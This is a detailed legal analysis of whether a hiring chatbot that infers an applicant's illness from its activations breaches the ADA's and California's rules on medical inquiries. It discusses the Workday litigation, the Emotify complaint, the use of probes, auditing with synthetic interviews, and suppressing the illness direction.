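National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists ten actions the EEOC plans to take, none of which concerns the ADA's rules on medical inquiries. The most prominent would rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which explain how to show that a selection test is valid. Those guidelines don't apply to disability discrimination, so rescinding them wouldn't change employers' duties under the ADA.

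States can add their own requirements. California's regulations on automated decision systems have covered both intentional discrimination and discriminatory effects since October 2025, and a similar Illinois law took effect in January 2026. A Texas AI law that took effect the same month requires proof of intent to discriminate.

### Who has to follow the rules

The employment part of the ADA covers employers with 15 or more employees, employment agencies, labor organizations and joint labor-management committees. It doesn't regulate a general chatbot's conversation with a consumer. If the tired applicant asks ChatGPT at home why they are always exhausted, ChatGPT may ask about their illnesses and medicines, because the conversation isn't part of a job application. The restrictions apply when an employer uses the same model to interview applicants.

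An employer is usually still responsible for a chatbot it buys from another company. The EEOC explained in the 2022 document that employers are in many cases responsible for tools that a vendor designs or runs for them. If an applicant told the vendor that a medical condition made a test difficult and the vendor did nothing, the employer would probably be liable even if it never heard about the problem.

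In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a federal court in California is considering, among other issues, whether the vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that used Workday's software, and was rejected each time. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court declined to treat Workday as an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday might be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly given it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants.

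The disability claims are still at an early stage. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, as HR Dive reported. In the amended complaint, Jill Hughes alleges that hiring algorithms can infer applicants' health from signs such as medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", and screen them out because of it. Something similar could happen to the tired applicant, whose career gap might look like a period of treatment.

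On June 22, 2026, the judge allowed this claim to go forward, rejecting Workday's objection that the new allegations went beyond the changes the court had permitted (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). She did not decide whether Workday's tools infer anyone's health or whether doing so would violate the ADA.

The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, including one for disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The same day, it asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. The hearing on that request is set for March 9, 2027, according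 to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). The court has approved the group only provisionally, and its approval doesn't cover the disability claims.

Mobley's and Hughes's disability claims are about screening out applicants, not medical inquiries. So the plaintiffs could win without the court deciding whether using software to infer an applicant's health is a medical inquiry or examination.

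## Whether an internal inference is a medical inquiry

The hiring chatbot asked the tired applicant only about experience and availability. If its network still came to represent the applicant as chronically ill, did the company make a medical inquiry? Searches up to December 2026 found no court decision that answers this. The answer may depend on what the company does with the inference, so we compare four versions of the interview, all before a conditional offer, when section 12112(d) of the ADA forbids medical examinations and disability-related inquiries.

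| Version | What happens | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The chatbot asks about the applicant's health | Whether it matters that the chatbot made up the question |
| Inferring | The chatbot asks ordinary questions, and an estimate of illness forms in its activations | Whether forming the estimate is an inquiry or examination |
| Reading | The employer measures the estimate with a probe | Whether probing the software counts as examining the applicant |
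| Suppressing | The employer edits the activations to remove the estimate | Whether the edit helps as a defense |

### The chatbot asks about health

A chatbot can ask about health without anyone having planned it. When an applicant mentions getting tired easily, a polite listener might ask whether they have seen a doctor, and a language model trained on human conversation may do the same. That question is likely to elicit information about a disability, so it breaches the inquiry rule however kindly the chatbot phrases it. The employment lawyer Robin Shea writes in Constangy's *Don't use AI to get around the ADA!* that a supervisor conducts a medical examination merely by asking a limping employee about a bad hip. (In the EEOC's terms this would be a disability-related inquiry.)

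The employer would have a weak argument that it never asked, even though nobody at the company wrote the question and its instructions may have forbidden it. The inquiry rule doesn't mention intent, and the employer chose software that writes its own questions.

California's rules on automated hiring tools are more explicit. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) forbids automated systems from asking questions likely to elicit information about a disability before a job offer. Its examples include "Have you ever taken medical leave?" and a question about leaving a job because of physical or mental limitations. Asking about an innocent explanation, such as a small child who keeps the applicant awake, could also be unlawful, because another rule forbids questions about family responsibilities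 unless they relate to specific working conditions.

### The chatbot only infers an illness

In the version with ordinary questions, the argument for a breach starts from what a test reveals. The Seventh Circuit held in *Karraker* that a personality test was a medical examination regardless of how the employer scored it, and *Nawara* treats an unlawful examination as discrimination even if the person has no disability. An applicant can lose a job over an estimate of illness without being asked about it. If the rule exists to keep health out of early hiring decisions, it should also apply to software that infers health from answers to ordinary questions.

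Shea makes a similar argument about software that estimates executives' risk of dementia from their speech, reportedly with about 80 percent accuracy. Although nobody asks the executives about their memory, Shea expects the EEOC to treat the assessment as a medical examination, and argues that it would be unlawful without a legal justification even if the employer never used the result.

But those employers wanted to know about their executives' health, and the company with the hiring chatbot didn't. Most of the EEOC's eight factors also favor the company. No health professional gives or interprets the interview, nobody designed it to reveal an illness, the employer isn't trying to learn about one, and the interview involves no medical setting or equipment. One factor can be enough to make a test medical, but it is hard to say which one would be enough here. The comparison with *Karraker*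 has the same problem, because psychologists designed the MMPI partly to reveal mental illness, while developers train a general language model to predict text.

The statute's wording also favors the company. Section 12112(d) forbids an employer to "conduct" a medical examination or "make inquiries of a job applicant" about disability. Drawing a conclusion from facts the applicant volunteered is neither of these in the ordinary sense of the words. A human recruiter who hears about the tiredness, the gap and the mornings may also suspect an illness. The ADA doesn't forbid that suspicion, though it does forbid rejecting the applicant because of the suspected illness.

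Hoffman (2017), a law professor, seems to assume this narrow reading in *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act*. She wants Congress to make employers tell applicants in writing if they intend to obtain health-related data by means other than medical examinations and inquiries. If data mining already counted as an inquiry, employers couldn't lawfully use it to learn about disabilities before an offer, even with notice. But her chapter is about data that employers buy or collect elsewhere, and doesn't discuss software that interviews the applicant.

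The comparison with a recruiter is also imperfect, because a recruiter's suspicions vary from day to day, whereas the same network processes every interview and may respond to the same cues in the same way thousands of times. A court might regard that as a procedure, the word the EEOC uses in its definition of a medical examination. Courts can also judge a product by what it does rather than what it is called. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker’s Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026) reports that a federal judge let an applicant argue that Amazon's online work-style assessment is a lie detector, which Massachusetts bans in hiring. That ruling came early in the case and depends on a different law, but it suggests that an old prohibition could cover a hiring test on that basis.

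The company has the better argument if the estimate stays in the activations and does not affect the model's output. Its argument is much weaker if the summary mentions "a possible health condition", because the recruiter then receives medical information that the company could not have asked for. An unexplained lower recommendation falls between these cases. It may be disparate treatment, because the system treated the applicant as ill, but the inquiry rule fits less well because the recruiter learns nothing about the applicant's health.

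A test based on the EEOC's withdrawn 2022 document would go further, since the agency objected to any tool that "could be used to identify" medical conditions. Almost any capable language model could be used that way, so a court might hesitate to adopt a test that would outlaw nearly all chatbot interviews, even those in which no one had looked for an illness.

### The complaint about Emotify

The closest current dispute is over Emotify, an emotional intelligence test that Criteria Corporation sells to employers. On October 6, 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the company. According to the ACLU (2026), applicants interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions. Clinical tests for autism use very similar tasks. The ACLU argues that Emotify is therefore likely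 to reveal information about a disability, which would make it a disability-related inquiry or a medical or psychological examination under both California law and the ADA. It also argues that the test may screen out qualified autistic applicants.

Emotify doesn't ask whether anyone is autistic, so the complaint supports the idea that a test can be a medical inquiry without asking a medical question. But the ACLU's argument depends on the test's content resembling a diagnostic test. The hiring chatbot's questions about experience and availability don't resemble anything a doctor would use to diagnose chronic fatigue. Even if the department agreed with the ACLU, the applicant would still have to show that ordinary questions become a medical inquiry because of what a network computes from the answers.

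The ACLU had made a similar complaint about ADEPT-15, a personality test from the consulting firm Aon. HR Dive reported that the test includes the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." According to the ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024), an autistic applicant with mental health disabilities had also filed charges with the EEOC under the ADA and other laws, and the charges were still pending then. Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* points out that nobody programmed ADEPT-15 to detect disability and that the applicant had never disclosed the diagnosis.

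The Emotify complaint is a request for an investigation, and we found no ruling on it. The department could also decide that the test unlawfully screens people out and leave open whether it is a medical examination.

### California's wording

California's regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2025, come closer than the ADA to covering an inference. They apply to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they cover a chatbot that only writes summaries for a recruiter. Under these rules, even a puzzle or a game can be a medical examination or disability-related inquiry if it is "likely to elicit information about a disability". In its announcement, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), the California Civil Rights Council said more cautiously that such assessments "may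 constitute an unlawful medical inquiry."

Eliciting information means drawing it out of someone, and the chatbot's neutral questions may not do that. The applicant has a stronger argument under another provision, which forbids inquiries that "directly or indirectly identify" a person as a member of a protected group, including those an employer makes through an automated system. The chatbot's question about availability is an inquiry. If the network combines the answer with the tiredness and the gap and represents the applicant as ill, the applicant can argue that the inquiry indirectly identified them. The company can respond that an estimate nobody reads doesn't identify anyone, especially if it is wrong. No court has decided between these readings.

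The regulations also require an employer that asks about availability to make clear that applicants need not disclose scheduling restrictions based on legally protected grounds. In the regulations' sample question, the employer asks when applicants are unavailable, excluding any time off they need because of religion, disability or a medical condition. An applicant whose illness makes mornings difficult then has no need to mention mornings, so the network has one less cue from which to infer the illness. This is simpler than removing an illness direction from the activations afterward, though applicants may still volunteer the restriction.

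Some changes during drafting favored employers. The California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024) defined a proxy as a neutral characteristic "correlated" with a protected one, but the final text requires it to be "closely correlated". Almost everyone who leaves a job for cancer treatment has a career gap, but most people with career gaps haven't had cancer, so an employer could argue that a gap is not a proxy for disability under the final definition.

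The state's law also reaches further than the ADA. It applies to employers with as few as five employees and treats an employer's agent as an employer. Maatman and colleagues explain that in *Mobley*, Judge Lin relied on the California Supreme Court's decision in *Raines* to hold that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring. *Raines* concerned medical questions asked before employment, according to the plaintiffs' *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2021). Lin also let claims under California law go ahead for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. A California company that sells hiring chatbots might therefore have to follow these rules for applicants elsewhere.

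### The employer reads the estimate

Now suppose the company attaches a linear probe to the chatbot and gets a score for chronic illness after each interview. This makes the case for a breach much stronger, because the employer is seeking health information. The probe resembles the EEOC's example of an employer taking applicants' blood pressure after they carry a box, which turns a lawful test of ability into a medical examination.

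The company's best argument is that the probe examines software. It measures 4,096 numbers in a network, and its score describes the network's estimate, which may be false. Section 12112(d) refers to inquiries "of a job applicant", and the applicant answers no extra questions for the probe.

The EEOC's 1995 guidance undermines this argument, because under it an employer may not ask a former employer or a relative anything it couldn't ask the applicant. Using a probe is much like asking someone else. The company could reply that a relative has private knowledge, whereas the network uses only what the applicant told the company's own chatbot. But the recruiter could read the transcript without learning that the applicant scores 0.87 for chronic illness, and the company would have no reason to compute the score if it added nothing to the transcript.

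Reading a health attribute from a model can still be harmful when the error rate is high. If a condition is rare, most of the users flagged for it may not have it, but the court in *Karraker* didn't require a test to diagnose anyone correctly to count as a medical examination.

California also prohibits coding application forms, "manually or electronically", to identify people by a protected characteristic. This rule seems to forbid a column of illness scores beside applicants' names. It allows coding for recordkeeping or statistical purposes, which would cover some audits but not a score that recruiters can see.

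The same probe might be lawful after a conditional offer, if the employer used it on everyone entering the same job category. In a lecture summarized in Boston University School of Law's *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act*, Hoffman called the period between the offer and the start of work a "window of opportunity" because an employer could use it to look for signs of future illness. But the employer couldn't lawfully compute the probe's scores during the interview and wait until after the offer to read them.

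### Illnesses the applicant doesn't have yet

The network might represent the tired applicant as healthy now but likely to develop depression. Hoffman argues that the ADA doesn't protect people from being rejected because of such a prediction. Its definition of disability covers people who have an impairment, have a record of one, or are regarded as having one, and someone who is only predicted to develop one fits none of these categories. When Hoffman wrote, analysts had already linked low credit scores to poor health, and Walmart had reportedly hired a company to identify workers who had back problems or were likely to become pregnant, with the stated purpose of giving them health advice.

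Hoffman proposes two amendments. The first would extend the "regarded as" rule to people whom an employer expects to develop an impairment, unless it would be both minor and short-lived. The second would require employers to disclose in writing that they use data mining or similar means to learn about health. She considers the objection that the first change would protect everyone instead of a vulnerable minority. She answers that the existing rule already protects healthy people whom an employer wrongly believes to be ill, and that a separate federal law protects healthy people from genetic discrimination.

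Even under Hoffman's amendments, applicants would have to prove that the employer mined or bought data, found information predicting illness, and acted on it. She thinks this may be "extremely difficult if not impossible" for many of them. It would be harder still with the hiring chatbot, because there is no purchase from a data broker to trace and perhaps nobody at the company knows that the estimate exists. Requiring notice wouldn't help much either, since an employer can't disclose an inference it doesn't know about.

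*Anticipating Disability*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the ADA already covers people who suffer because someone expects them to become disabled. It concedes that courts have largely rejected such claims, but attributes this to a flawed reading of the statute. In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), the Supreme Court held that HIV infection is an impairment from the moment of infection, because the virus begins to damage blood cells immediately, so it did not have to decide about conditions whose effects lie entirely in the future. Justice Rehnquist warned that one of the plaintiff's arguments would make everyone with a genetic marker for a serious disease "disabled". Shea's view that employers generally may not reject someone over a condition they might develop is therefore stronger than the case law supports.

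A case could thus depend on exactly what a direction in the activations represents. An applicant may have a "regarded as" claim if the network represents them as ill, but perhaps not if it represents them as likely to become ill. Researchers who built the direction from texts about both kinds of people couldn't tell whether it measures current illness or future risk. The inquiry rule might still apply in both situations, since it also protects people without disabilities.

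### Auditing without examining applicants

To check whether its chatbot estimates illness, a company has to do some of the things the law restricts. Researchers need to know which people are ill to train and test a health probe, and using the probe produces more health estimates. If the company asks real applicants for their diagnoses before an offer to check its software for bias, it breaks the rule the audit was meant to help it follow. The ADA's exception for voluntary disclosure covers affirmative action programs for people with disabilities, and it isn't clear that an audit qualifies.

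Synthetic interviews avoid this problem because a character invented by a language model has no medical privacy. The company can create as many matched pairs as it needs, with the same career gap but different reasons for it. But a model that plays an ill applicant tends to write about being ill, so a good result on these interviews may not hold for real people.

Volunteers who aren't applying for a job at the company could provide more realistic interviews. The ADA's inquiry rules cover applicants and employees, so an outside research group could presumably recruit people with known conditions, explain the purpose and pay them for a mock interview. The company's own staff would be a poor choice, because the rules cover them and some might not feel free to refuse.

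The research group should keep the names and diagnoses and give the company only results for groups. Averages can still reveal individuals if the groups are small or the company receives updates too often. If the average illness score is 0.100 for 50 volunteers and 0.115 after one more joins, the new volunteer must have scored 0.865:

51 × 0.115 − 50 × 0.100 = 0.865

The group should therefore set a minimum size for each condition and release results in batches.

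To learn how the chatbot behaves with actual applicants, the company could run the probe on their interviews, add up the scores automatically and never store individual ones. California's exception for statistical purposes might allow this, although the accompanying recordkeeping rules list race, sex and national origin but not disability. Under the ADA, the company would have to argue that it makes no inquiry about any one applicant if its software keeps only a total. No court has considered this argument, so it is safer to compare the summaries themselves, which requires no health estimate.

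California's retention rule complicates the plan to discard individual scores. Employers must keep for four years the data that go into an automated system or result from its use. A probe score might count, and conceivably the activations might too. Llama 3.1 8B computes 32 × 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream, so at two bytes per number, the activations for a 5,000-token interview take up about 1.3 gigabytes. A company could instead store the transcript and the exact version of the model and recompute the activations when needed, but nobody has established that this satisfies the rule.

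The rule also covers data that an employer or vendor uses to develop or customize a system for a particular employer. If a company fits a health edit to labeled interviews with real people, it may have to keep their diagnoses for four years. This is another reason to use synthetic interviews to find the direction and reserve volunteers for the final test, with the research group holding their data.

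A court can also let a company keep an audit secret. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe an order of May 29, 2026 in the Workday case. The court denied the plaintiffs' request for the data from Workday's bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. A fact sheet that mentioned the tests didn't waive this protection. Companies may be more willing to look for a health effect if the results will be confidential, but rejected applicants then can't find out what the tests showed.

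### Suppression as a defense

If the company successfully edits the chatbot's activations to remove any estimate of illness, it can say that nothing left could be called an inquiry or an examination. It can add that it found a risk and acted on it, which the law should encourage.

Deleting the estimate in a later layer doesn't help the employer under the inquiry rule, even if the edit works. The rule covers even information that the employer never uses, so if forming the estimate is already a breach, the deletion comes too late. If forming it isn't a breach, the employer doesn't need the defense. Suppression is more useful against a claim of disparate treatment, where the employer has to show that illness didn't affect the decision.

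Ablating the illness direction v also requires computing vᵀh, the score that a probe along v would give. A company that ablates the direction while the chatbot runs therefore calculates an illness score for every applicant at every token, even if it discards the score immediately. If the edit uses the same direction throughout the network, engineers can avoid this by multiplying the weights that write to the residual stream by I − vvᵀ in advance. The layers then add nothing along v, and the model never computes a separate score. A court may consider this difference trivial, but the change is easy to implement and prevents anyone from logging the scores by accident.

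Looking for an illness direction also changes what the company can say about its product. Workday told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". A language model can learn to represent such characteristics without anyone training it to, so the statement wouldn't rule out a user model. A company that has found and edited an illness direction knows that its chatbot can represent illness. If it later drops the edit to save money, the applicant's lawyers will ask it to explain that decision.

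California law gives the company a reason to test the edit well. In a discrimination case, evidence of anti-bias testing or the lack of it is relevant, including the testing's quality, efficacy, recency and scope, its results, and the company's response to them. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-bias testing among the regulations' requirements, but the regulations only make it relevant as evidence. They also don't extend this provision to the rules on medical inquiries. A single test at launch would be weak evidence after the company had replaced the model, because the direction found in the old model may have no meaning in the new one.

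The company would presumably have to give up the tests' confidentiality to use them in court. The order in the Workday case protected tests that the company had only mentioned in public. An employer that argues in court that its edit works should expect the applicant's experts to ask for the data.

Suppression can also make discrimination harder to prove. An edit may remove illness from the direction that auditors measure, while later layers infer it again in another form. A probe would then detect no illness, even though the summaries remained less favorable. Anyone who has to prove, as Hoffman describes, that an employer found health information and acted on it would lose the most direct evidence. To preserve that evidence, the company should keep the unedited model, the edit and the transcripts, so that an independent expert can run the same interview with and without the edit. It should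 also treat the summaries as the main evidence, since the recruiter acted on them.

Even perfect suppression wouldn't answer a claim that the chatbot screens out people with disabilities. If it marks down everyone with a two-year career gap, an applicant who stopped work for cancer treatment is worse off whether or not the network represents cancer. California's rules don't require this applicant to present statistics comparing people with and without disabilities. The employer must show business necessity, as under the ADA, and also that no less discriminatory criterion would serve its goals as effectively. If another company had suppressed health estimates without making its summaries less useful, the applicant could argue that this employer had a less discriminatory alternative and didn't use it.

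The duty to accommodate limits how much the company may remove. An applicant who needs flexible mornings because of an illness may be entitled to them, and California forbids employers from rejecting an applicant because they will need an accommodation. If the edit makes the chatbot drop the request from its notes, the employer may never consider it. The company could have the chatbot recognize accommodation requests before the edit applies and send them, in the applicant's own words, to a trained staff member. That person can ask the follow-up questions the law allows, while the recruiter gets a summary of the applicant's experience.
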